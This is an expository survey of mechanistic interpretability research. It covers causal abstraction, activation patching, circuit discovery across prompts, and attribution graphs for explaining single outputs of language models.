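*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), an early application of causal abstraction to language, did not rely on an average. It studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "some" and "not" in complicated ways. A network based on BERT, a language model from 2018, got 88% of the answers right, and an older type of network got 46%. The high-level models computed the relation between two matching phrases and used it to determine the answer.

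They didn't expect the match to be perfect for every input, so they looked for the largest set of inputs on which it was perfect. They took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and tried all million ordered pairs of base and source input. They linked two examples if patching worked in both directions, and searched for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. For almost all of the phrase types they tried, the high-level model was exact on a significant number of examples in the BERT-based network, but the groups were much smaller in the older network. They said their analysis is valid only for the inputs in such a group.

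This suits single-case explanation much better than an average does, because we can check whether an input belongs to the group. One weakness is that some patches should leave the answer unchanged, and an activation that has no effect on the answer passes those tests easily. Geiger, Lu and colleagues required only one pair in each group for which the high-level model predicted a change.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) returned to this approach after interchange intervention accuracy had become the standard measure. They look for groups of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs work in both directions, then train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group. The classifier guards against a circular result, since inputs selected for passing the tests will score highly on them. Like Geiger, Lu and colleagues, they leave out inputs that the network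 gets wrong.

In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, read a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?" It was right more than 98% of the time. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list, but only 24% of all input pairs passed the test in both directions. The successes came mainly from questions about the first three statements and the last one. When Li and colleagues selected only inputs with those questions, the hypothesis's accuracy was 90%, and when they selected inputs with a classifier that used the network's internal features, it was 98%. The position hypothesis may well explain an answer about the second statement, but it explains an answer about the sixth poorly, even though the network's overall accuracy suggests that it answers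 both kinds of question equally reliably.

In another experiment, high scores within a group were less informative. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, for the part of an activation that represents which language people speak in a given city. Accuracy was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% when the base and source cities were both English-speaking or both Spanish-speaking. In those cases the patch is supposed to leave the language unchanged, so the 98% mostly shows that the patch does no damage. To explain why the network gave English as the language of one city, we would want to know whether a patch from a Spanish-speaking city changes the answer to Spanish, and patches between languages were the ones that failed.

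A third experiment shows how a wrong hypothesis can pass every test on a group of inputs. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to work out whether a statement of the form "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" is true, where o₁, o₂ and o₃ are simpler statements. At one place in the network, an activation seemed to carry the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78%. This worked mostly on inputs where "o₁ and o₂" was false. On those inputs the final answer equals o₃, so an activation that carries only o₃ looks as if it carries the answer.

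The measured accuracy is close to what we would expect if the activation carried only o₃. Suppose each simple statement is true half the time. When o₃ is true on the source input, the patched network and the high-level model both output "true". Otherwise, they agree only if "o₁ and o₂" has the same truth value on both inputs, which has a probability of 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%. The expected accuracy is therefore 50% + 50% × 62.5%, or about 81%.

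Suppose we want to explain one output, on an input where o₃ is true and "o₁ and o₂" is false. If we take source inputs only from the same group, the hypotheses "this activation carries the answer" and "this activation carries o₃" predict the same result for every patch. We can tell them apart only by using source inputs from outside the group. Li and colleagues used the failures to add the missing variable, and they recovered the whole formula by repeating the procedure.

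Pîslar and colleagues instead let the high-level model vary with the input. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers perfectly and tested which partial sums it had computed at each layer. Up to layer 4 it held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. In between, none of the high-level models with a partial sum was fully accurate. Their combined model assigns some inputs to one high-level model and some to another, and gives the remaining inputs no internal variables. It becomes less accurate as it is used to explain more inputs. The last group is useful to anyone studying a single output because it identifies the inputs the researchers can't explain.

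### When the network gets it wrong

Suppose a network follows a simple model except on one kind of input, where it gives the wrong answer. We could attribute the error to a faulty value of one of the model's variables, or we could say that the model describes this network inaccurately and look for a more exact one.

For example, suppose the same-or-different network is damaged so that h₄ is always 0 and the network can no longer detect when x₄ is greater than x₃. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the second pair differs and the correct output is "different relations". But h₃ and h₄ are both 0, so p = q = 0, y = 0, and the network outputs "same relation".

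According to the first answer, the network misrepresented the last two objects as the same. Geiger and colleagues find this a natural description of such a case, and suggest that the misrepresentation may help to explain the wrong output. We can support this answer with a patch. On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), h₃ is 1 and h₄ is 0, a state that normally indicates a difference. If we patch these values into the faulty run, y becomes 0.01 and the network's answer is correct. In the faulty run, the high-level rule for C still holds, and only the value of B₂ that goes into it is wrong.

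We could instead replace the simple model. In the damaged network, h₃ and h₄ are unequal only when x₃ is greater than x₄. If we change the rule for B₂ to "0 if A₃ is greater than A₄, and otherwise 1", the high-level model is exact on all 16 inputs again. By the strict definition, the damaged network implements this new model and not the old one. Under the new model, the network also misrepresents nothing, because B₂ now stands for something the network computes correctly on every input.

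Geiger and colleagues leave the question open, but they suggest reasons why the simple model might still explain more. It is simpler, and routinely preferring simple models may lead to better predictions. The larger system that contains the network might also tend to correct the wrong answer, in which case the simple model would describe the behaviour that these corrections move the network towards. They conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we are sometimes willing to prefer a less accurate abstraction.

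These are better reasons for using the simple model in general than for using it to explain this output. A tendency towards correction shows up over many runs, but nothing corrects the network during a single forward pass. The two answers are the same for the later part of the run, where the network compares B₁ with B₂ and computes that they are equal, but they differ on why B₂ was 1. Under the simple model's rule, B₂ should have been 0, so that model can't explain the value, but the more exact model can.

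However, a more exact model doesn't necessarily explain an error. We could always make the simple model accurate by adding "except on this input". This would correctly imply that the network would have done better on other inputs, but it wouldn't identify what about this input led to the wrong answer. The revised rule for B₂ is better because it specifies a condition that we can change, namely that x₄ is greater than x₃.

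Some errors can't be misrepresentations of this kind. The undamaged network was wrong about (200, 0, 1, 0), where h₁ = 200, h₂ = 0, h₃ = 1 and h₄ = 0. Both pairs count as different, as they should, but the rule that combines them fails. We can tell that the second pair counts as different because h₃ and h₄ have the same values here as on (1, 0, 1, 0), which the network answers correctly. The first pair does too, since h₁ and h₂ are far from equal. To explain this error we need a model with variables for the sizes of the two differences, because the network's answer depends on whether one is more than 199 times the other.

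We can better tell the two kinds of error apart by moving the suspect activations from the faulty run into other runs. Repairing the output with a patch isn't enough, because replacing h₁ = 200 with h₁ = 1 in the second example corrects the answer, just as a patch did in the damaged network. When we move the activations, the zeros from h₃ and h₄ in the damaged network act as "same" wherever we put them. The 200 and 0 from the undamaged network act as "different" in a run where the second pair matches, and as "same" in a run where the second pair differs by 1, so they have no consistent wrong meaning that could explain the error.

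## Do inputs of the same kind go through the same mechanism?

A circuit found for a whole task explains a particular output only if the network used that circuit to produce it. The usual method of finding circuits doesn't check this, because it averages over many prompts before selecting a circuit.

### How averaging produces a circuit

The search starts with a list of the network's connections, each running from one component to a later one that takes its output as input. The components are attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that transform each position in the text separately). GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, and a model with 8 billion parameters has about a million. The search scores each connection by the effect of corrupting it, averaged over a dataset, as in Wu and Barez's formula. It then adds connections to the circuit, starting with the highest averages,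 until the circuit preserves enough of the network's behaviour.

Measuring the scores by patching takes a separate run for every connection, so most researchers estimate them from gradients, which describe how sensitive the output is to small changes. Deciding when to stop adding connections requires a measure of faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is disabled. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common formula:

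faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one, G is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with everything disabled. If the gap is 4 in the full network, −1 with everything disabled and 3 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8, about what researchers usually aim for. Faithfulness is above 1 if the circuit does better than the full network, and below 0 if it does worse than the network with everything disabled.

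Suppose that a network handles 100 prompts by three separate routes, and that each route consists of one connection:

| Connection | Score on 45 prompts | Score on 45 others | Score on the last 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 |

A search that keeps two connections will keep P and Q. If the gap is 4 on prompts whose route is intact and 0 on the rest, the average gap is 3.6 and the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. But the circuit is useless for the last 10 prompts, and on each of the others one of its two connections is idle. The search would also miss a connection that raised the gap by 2 on half of the prompts and lowered it by 2 on the other half, because its average effect would be zero.

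### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues deliberately created this situation by mixing prompts from two unrelated tasks. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was to read a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and complete "Box D contains the". They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a circuit on each task alone and on an equal mix of the two. Each circuit contained 5% of the network's connections.

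| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works for the other task, but the circuit from the mixture is faithful to both. Of its connections, 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit and 2% in neither. So the search had combined two mechanisms, and the faithfulness scores did not show this.

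These percentages also show that a circuit's performance depends only loosely on which connections it includes. The mixed circuit kept 43% of the addition circuit's connections, but its score on addition didn't fall.

With the same scoring method, Rai and colleagues got similar results for all ten combinations of model and task pair they tried. A cruder estimate of the scores gave the same pattern in seven of nine combinations. One of the exceptions was addition and boxes in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes. Rai and colleagues conclude that a search can merge mechanisms without anyone noticing, but doesn't always do so.

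### Variants of one task

Even prompts that people regard as one task may go through different mechanisms. To test this, Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks. In the name task, for example, they added a third person, changed the order of the names or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant and tried it on the others. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit by more than the noise expected from a limited set of test prompts.

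They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. They regard these 7 pairs as their best evidence for distinct mechanisms. Three of the 7, one from each model, compare a variant that uses names with one that uses letters.

These results are better evidence for a weaker conclusion. Even in those 7 pairs, the transferred circuits had a faithfulness of between 0.39 and 0.96, far higher than the addition circuit's on boxes. The noise allowance also covers only the choice of test prompts, not the circuit search, which is noisy too. When Rai and colleagues searched two halves of the same variant, only 58% of the connections in either circuit were in both. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on sentences that begin with the repeated name scored 0.89 on sentences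 with an extra clause, while the circuit found on the extra-clause sentences themselves scored only 0.56. So when a circuit transfers in only one direction, the reason may be that one search went better than the other.

Noise is a less plausible explanation for one of their results. They compared questions about different positions in a list of eight boxes, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The circuit for the first position scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on the first seven positions, but 0.27 on the eighth. The circuits for the second to sixth positions scored only 0.29 to 0.63 on the eighth, while the eighth position's own circuit scored 0.93. Six separate circuit searches are unlikely to go wrong at the same position by chance.

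### Grouping the prompts first

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before averaging, then searching for a circuit in each group. They list the connections that account for 99% of each prompt's total score and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar lists.

On mixtures of tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task in all three models, although the algorithm had no task labels. Within a single task, the results varied. For the 7 pairs of variants that had failed in both directions, all of the name prompts and 87–99% of the box prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with about half under random grouping. The groups' circuits clearly covered different variants in four of these pairs and weakly in a fifth. Random grouping produced this separation in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method wasn't consistently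 better than random grouping.

Within a task, Rai and colleagues also had to specify how many groups the algorithm should form. When the number was set automatically, the algorithm typically formed ten groups where there were only two or three variants. They therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, to test by comparing the circuits. The comparison with random groups is essential because circuits from any two sets of prompts will differ somewhat.

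### One circuit per prompt

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method relies on the way attention heads choose which words to read. How strongly a head attends to a word depends on how well the activation at that word matches the activation at the position doing the reading, and the head's weights determine which directions in the two activations count as a match. Each activation is a sum of contributions from earlier components. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each component contributed along each direction. Franco and colleagues call such a contribution a signal. For a head that attended to a certain word, the method works as follows:

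1. Estimate how much each signal contributed to the attention on that word.
2. Remove the signals from the calculation, largest first, until the attention falls below a threshold.
3. Count the removed signals as causes, and repeat the procedure for the heads that sent them.

The trace starts from the components that directly raise the score of the right answer and works back towards the input. A single forward pass supplies all the activations, so there is no need for a source input or a patched run. (Attribution graphs, another way to explain one prompt, need a more interpretable substitute for part of the network.)

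Each step tests whether a head would still have attended to a word, not whether the network would still have given its answer. The method can therefore detect a main head even if a backup would have kept the answer the same without it. But a chain of such steps doesn't guarantee that the first link made a difference to the last, as the case of the hiker and the boulder showed.

Franco and colleagues traced up to 3,000 prompts from the name task in each of three models, leaving out those the model got wrong. The prompts used 15 wordings, each with both orders of the names. They found no single circuit for the task in any of the models, but many circuits fell into families. These families followed the order of the names in GPT-2 small and the wording in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design. Neither factor separated the circuits cleanly in Gemma-2 2B.

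Rai and colleagues' grouping method gives some independent support for this. It also separated GPT-2 small's prompts roughly by name order, but it put both orders in the same group for Qwen and Llama.

Some of the differences are substantial. The head that GPT-2 small uses to copy the name to the output is active with both name orders, but different signals direct it. When the answer is the second name, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head responds to that mark. When the answer is the first name, the copying head relies on more general marks of repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are suggestive at best.

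Other differences are trivial. Two of Pythia's families use nearly the same heads in nearly the same way, but one has an extra step. The phrase "commuting to the station" puts a second "to" in the sentence, so a head marks which "to" comes before the answer.

Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. In Gemma and the multilingual model mGPT, mostly the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, but the signals between them grouped by language. In Gemma, the circuits for two languages differed more when the languages were further apart in grammar and ancestry, although four languages give only six pairs. So whether an English and a French sentence go through the same mechanism depends on whether we compare components or signals.

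### Components and neurons

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much the answer depends on the level of detail. They studied six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of units as that prompt's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

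They define consistency as the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they took the accuracy a task lost when they disabled its own circuit and subtracted the average accuracy it lost when they disabled the other tasks' circuits. They did this for whole components and for single neurons inside the MLP blocks.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
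|---|---|---|
| Units in each network | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Prompts from one task share most of their circuit components. But disabling another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as disabling its own, so the shared components may be needed for everything the network does. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. This overlap between prompts is therefore poor evidence that they share a mechanism specific to their task.

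The result for neurons is the opposite. Few neurons recur across a task's prompts. These few matter much more to that task than to others, but they make up only a small part of any one prompt's circuit.

The choice of scoring method also affects which components a circuit contains. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with a second method and found the same contrast between components and neurons. But the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical. With the first method alone, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. A difference between two circuits can therefore come from the scoring method as easily as from the network.

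### Different parts, same algorithm

A defender of general explanations can reply that an algorithm doesn't have to use the same parts every time. One example is the network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The first pair differs in both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), but h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0 on the first input, while h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1 on the second. If we searched for a circuit on each input separately, we would find h₁ in one and h₂ in the other. Yet B₁ is 0 on both inputs, and the same high-level model is exact for both.

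The low consistency of neurons may have a similar explanation. Adding 20 and 40 presumably uses some neurons that adding 31 and 12 does not, even if the network follows the same procedure for both.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show that the reply can be right about language models. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". They varied only how common the words were in the training data. From five Pythia models they extracted 75 circuits, three for each model and frequency condition. The circuits' connections differed with word frequency, and the circuits for rare words were larger, as if the network had a special mechanism for them.

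This impression disappeared when Makou and colleagues tested the circuits on other words. Connections found for only one frequency band helped with all the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Patches between frequency bands also worked, which indicates that the network represents the relevant information the same way for common and rare words. Repeating the search within a single band also produced different circuits. They conclude that many sets of connections can carry out the same computation, and that the search picks one of them more or less arbitrarily.

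They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Separate experiments confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected this in all six. Their negative result is still limited, because the tests could miss advantages smaller than roughly one to three percentage points of accuracy and did not cover differences between positions in the text or between features within a component.

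This means that a low overlap between two circuits can't establish that their mechanisms differ. It doesn't refute Rai and colleagues, because a change in word frequency is much smaller than a change of position in a list or a switch from names to letters.

Whether two algorithms are the same can be a matter of degree. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare the internal representations of separate networks to judge whether they share an algorithm, without having to identify it. They tested this on six hand-designed procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sort the list first and two look for duplicates. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 among themselves, but only 0.01 when compared with the duplicate-finding ones.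 "It sorts the list and checks the result" is true of all four sorting procedures, while a more detailed description might be true of only one. Likewise, a coarse enough explanation of a language model could hold for every prompt in a task, but it would tell us less about each output.

The reply also restricts how we can map activations to high-level variables. In the small network, one mapping covers both inputs because B₁ depends on h₁ and h₂ together. If we could choose new activations for every prompt, we could make almost any algorithm fit, just as we can usually find a direction that changes a single answer if we search for one. Anyone who says that GPT-2 small follows one algorithm for both name orders should therefore specify in advance which activations carry each variable in each order.

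### How to tell them apart

Before comparing mechanisms, researchers need to know how much two circuits differ through noise alone, which they can measure by repeating the circuit search within one group of prompts, as Makou and colleagues did. They can then run each group's circuit on the other group's prompts, keeping only the connections that the search selected. Many studies also keep every other connection that leaves a selected component. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

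If the circuits work on each other's prompts, there is little reason to think that the mechanisms differ. If they don't, the network may still be following the same algorithm with different parts. Activation patching can separate these possibilities, provided that some of the patches ought to change the answer:

| Patches between the groups | Patches within each group | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
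| Match the high-level model | Match the same model | Same algorithm, represented the same way |
| Don't match | Match the same model, with different activations | Same algorithm, different parts |
| Don't match | Match different models | Different algorithms |

In the first two cases the general explanation still holds, although in the second the heads involved aren't the same for every output. In the third, it is wrong about at least one of the groups. We can't tell which case we are in from a high interchange intervention accuracy over both groups together.

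Questions about lists seem to belong at least partly to the third case. Li, Tan and colleagues used patching to test the hypothesis that Gemma finds an answer by its position, and the hypothesis passed mainly for the first three statements and the last. Rai and colleagues used a different model and method, and their circuits also treated the last position differently.

The two name orders in GPT-2 small are harder to classify. The network might exclude the repeated name itself, or it might work out whether that name came first or second and choose the name in the other position. Both rules give the same answer on ordinary sentences, but patching can make them disagree. Suppose we run the network on "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and patch in only the information about the repeated name from a sentence where Tom comes before Anna and is repeated. If the network uses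 position, it should switch from "Mary" to "John", but if it excludes a name, it should exclude "Tom" and have no clear preference between "Mary" and "John".

Makelov and colleagues reversed the average preference by patching a direction for position, which suggests that position matters a good deal. But the average could again hide a difference between two groups of sentences. Running the same patch separately on each name order would show whether both depend on position to the same extent.

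## Can an explanation be built for one prompt at a time?

Researchers can avoid merging different mechanisms by explaining each prompt separately, as Franco and colleagues did with attention heads. The best-known method of this kind produces an attribution graph, a map of the steps by which a network reached one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed it at the AI company Anthropic and described it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

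### Building the graph

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. The method therefore replaces the MLP blocks with a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of millions of features, each of which ideally responds to one kind of thing. If xₗ is the list of numbers entering layer l, the features' activations there are

aₗ = J(Eₗxₗ)

where Eₗ is a table of weights and J sets any value below a threshold to 0. A feature can contribute to its own layer's MLP block and to every later one, so the substitute for block l outputs

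ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Training adjusts the weights E and D to bring ŷₗ close to the block's real output, yₗ, with a penalty for having many features active at once. In the largest version for an 18-layer research model, about 88 of 10 million features are active on an average token.

The network with these substitutes gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the substitute separately for each prompt. They add the difference yₗ − ŷₗ back in as a fixed error term, and they fix the rescaling factors and the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each position is influenced by the others, at their values for that prompt. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and scores exactly. This match is not evidence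 for the explanation, because the error terms would guarantee it even if the features were useless.

With so much held fixed, the total input to a feature is a simple sum, in which each earlier feature contributes its activation times a weight. Here are some invented numbers for a feature that promotes the word "Austin":

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
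| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 44% |
| "Say a capital" feature | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 36% |
| "Dallas" feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 11% |
| Error term | | | 0.5 | 9% |
| Total | | | 5.5 | 100% |

To measure a feature's influence on the output, the method multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the results. If the feature in the table supplies half of the input to the score of "Austin", then "Texas" has a 22% influence on that score through this path. A direct connection that supplied another 10% would bring the total to 32%. The shares don't reflect whether a contribution is positive or negative, so a feature that strongly opposes the answer also counts as influential.

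Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues keep the features that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 connections. They group the remaining features by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing those features' contributions in the original network.

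### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and another from "capital" features to features that promote saying a capital. The two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". The graph also connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the network seems to use both a route through the state and a direct one.

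When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it named things that weren't capitals. They then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

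In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar steps in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the network's own neurons rather than substitute features. When they disabled a group of neurons for capital cities, the most likely answer changed from "Austin" to "Texas", as if the network had completed only the first step. Disabling a group for Dallas and Texas lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" next at 22.1%. "Austin" was still the most likely answer, so by the but-for test that group did not cause the choice of word, although it greatly increased the lead of "Austin" over other answers.

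### What belongs to this prompt

The graph is a single-case explanation in the sense that it contains only features active on this run, at their actual strengths. The attention patterns and error terms also come from this run. Another prompt about Dallas would give a different graph.

The features are the same for every prompt. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku learned its weights from about 16 billion tokens of text, and these fixed weights are the obvious candidate for the generalisation that Hitchcock and Woodward require. But a connection in a graph combines a direct weight, which never changes, with the effect of attention heads, which varies from prompt to prompt.

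Researchers also label features using text other than the prompt being explained. They decide that a feature means "Texas" by reading other passages that activate it and looking at which words it promotes. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds to passages about law and government in Texas, and the legal part has little to do with this answer. Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled a feature as "sums ending in 5" because of the text that followed it, but it was for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They could correct the label by trying every two-digit addition, but such a complete check isn't possible for a feature about, say, harmful requests.

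A label may also make a feature seem more general than it is. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no feature was active on all twelve. The label "say 'during'" would accurately describe a feature's role in a given graph, but it would wrongly suggest that the network uses that feature whenever it outputs "during".

### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

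An explanation built for one prompt is incomplete partly because of error terms, which influence the output but are themselves unexplained. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, features and input tokens supplied 80% of the input to the other nodes, weighted by importance. But only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error term. Pruning a graph leaves more unexplained, and cutting the graph for an acronym prompt from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the first of these scores from 0.87 to 0.70. In the worst cases, almost nothing is explained. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

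Graphs also omit inactive features, even if their inactivity affected the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to know that those features were suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", so explaining even one output may require a second prompt.

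The original method also took attention as given. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph showed only that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, not why the model attended to it.

### Explaining attention

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. Like Franco and colleagues, they broke down the match that draws a head's attention to a word. Its score is qWk, where q is the activation at the reading position, k the activation at the word and W a table of weights. If each activation is the sum of two features, the score splits into four parts:

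(q₁ + q₂)W(k₁ + k₂) = q₁Wk₁ + q₁Wk₂ + q₂Wk₁ + q₂Wk₂

The largest parts identify the pairs of features that drew the head's attention. In the Aunt Sally example, the heads responded partly to names in general and partly to the names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from those heads' input at "Sally", the model suggested common names for aunts instead. To get this effect, they had to remove the feature from the input to 3–10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated when they changed fewer. When they froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

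Kamath and colleagues also used the method to correct a wrong guess of their own. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They expected it to work out the banana's colour and compare that with the colour in the question. They found instead that some attention heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, while others attend to it when the colour doesn't fit. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to those heads changed "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

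Some of the gap remains. Positions compete for a head's attention, so a high score at one word explains little without the scores at the others, and the method doesn't automatically identify which of the others matter. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to "1945" because of a "correct answer" feature there, but error terms hid much of how the network had identified the answer as correct. Kamath and colleagues also had to use a different kind of feature, for which effects through MLP blocks are no longer simple sums. They warn that the resulting connections may be even more specific to one prompt.

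### Weights for every prompt

Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as only "locally valid", though they would ideally like connections that hold on every input. The direct weights between features are a possible starting point because they don't depend on the prompt, but many of the connections they give are spurious. Millions of features share the same lists of numbers, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, even if the two features are never active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, many of the very largest positive weights were between features that were never active together.

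One remedy multiplies the direct weight V from a source s to a target t by how active the source tends to be when the target is active:

adjusted weight = V × (average of aₛaₜ) / (average of aₜ)

Suppose the target has an activation of 1 on 10 texts out of 1,000. One source, with V = 0.5, has an activation of 3 on eight of those ten. Its adjusted weight is 0.5 × 24/10 = 1.2. A second source has V = 5 but is never active with the target, so its adjusted weight is 0. This adjustment removes many meaningless connections, but it would also remove a source with V = −5 that always keeps the target inactive, which may be what we wanted to find.

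Restricting the domain worked better. On "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit changed but the size hardly did. They then examined the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the direct weights among these features made sense, and together they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59, so in this case the explanation of one output was an instance of a general one.

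### Grouping and labelling by machine

After Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for other companies' models, several groups tried to automate the step researchers do by hand.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features by how they behave on a handful of related prompts. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B seems to respond to the word "is". On the other prompts it also responds to "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so it probably promotes that word. To test the groups, they suppressed one state's features and amplified another's. The answer switched to the other state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% with random features. With Texas as the target, the switch succeeded for 40 of 49 states with their groups and for 38 with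 groups that people had labelled. The success rate for the first names of painters was only 18.9%.

These rates are best-case results. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features for the city, the state and the capital, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the best result. Amplifying features that promote "Austin" should produce "Austin" however the network normally reaches that answer. The swaps are therefore better evidence that the labels are right than that the network used those steps to produce its original answer.

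Arora and colleagues automate the whole process. For each neuron, they calculate how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next word. They group neurons with similar profiles across many prompts, and a language model writes a description of each group. Another model then predicts the profile from the description alone. For eight groups from the Dallas circuit, its predictions of which words activate a group had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual values, about the same as when it used an expert's descriptions (0.78). For effects on the next word, the automatic descriptions led to a higher correlation than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65).

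They also studied a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to tell a hurried user to take five leftover pills at once. They formed groups using about 150 variants of the prompt, then tested them on the original, where 28% of responses were harmful. Disabling a group that responds to "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling a group that responds to the user's word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Across the variants, harmful advice was also more common where the first group contributed less and the second more, which is consistent with the results on the original prompt.

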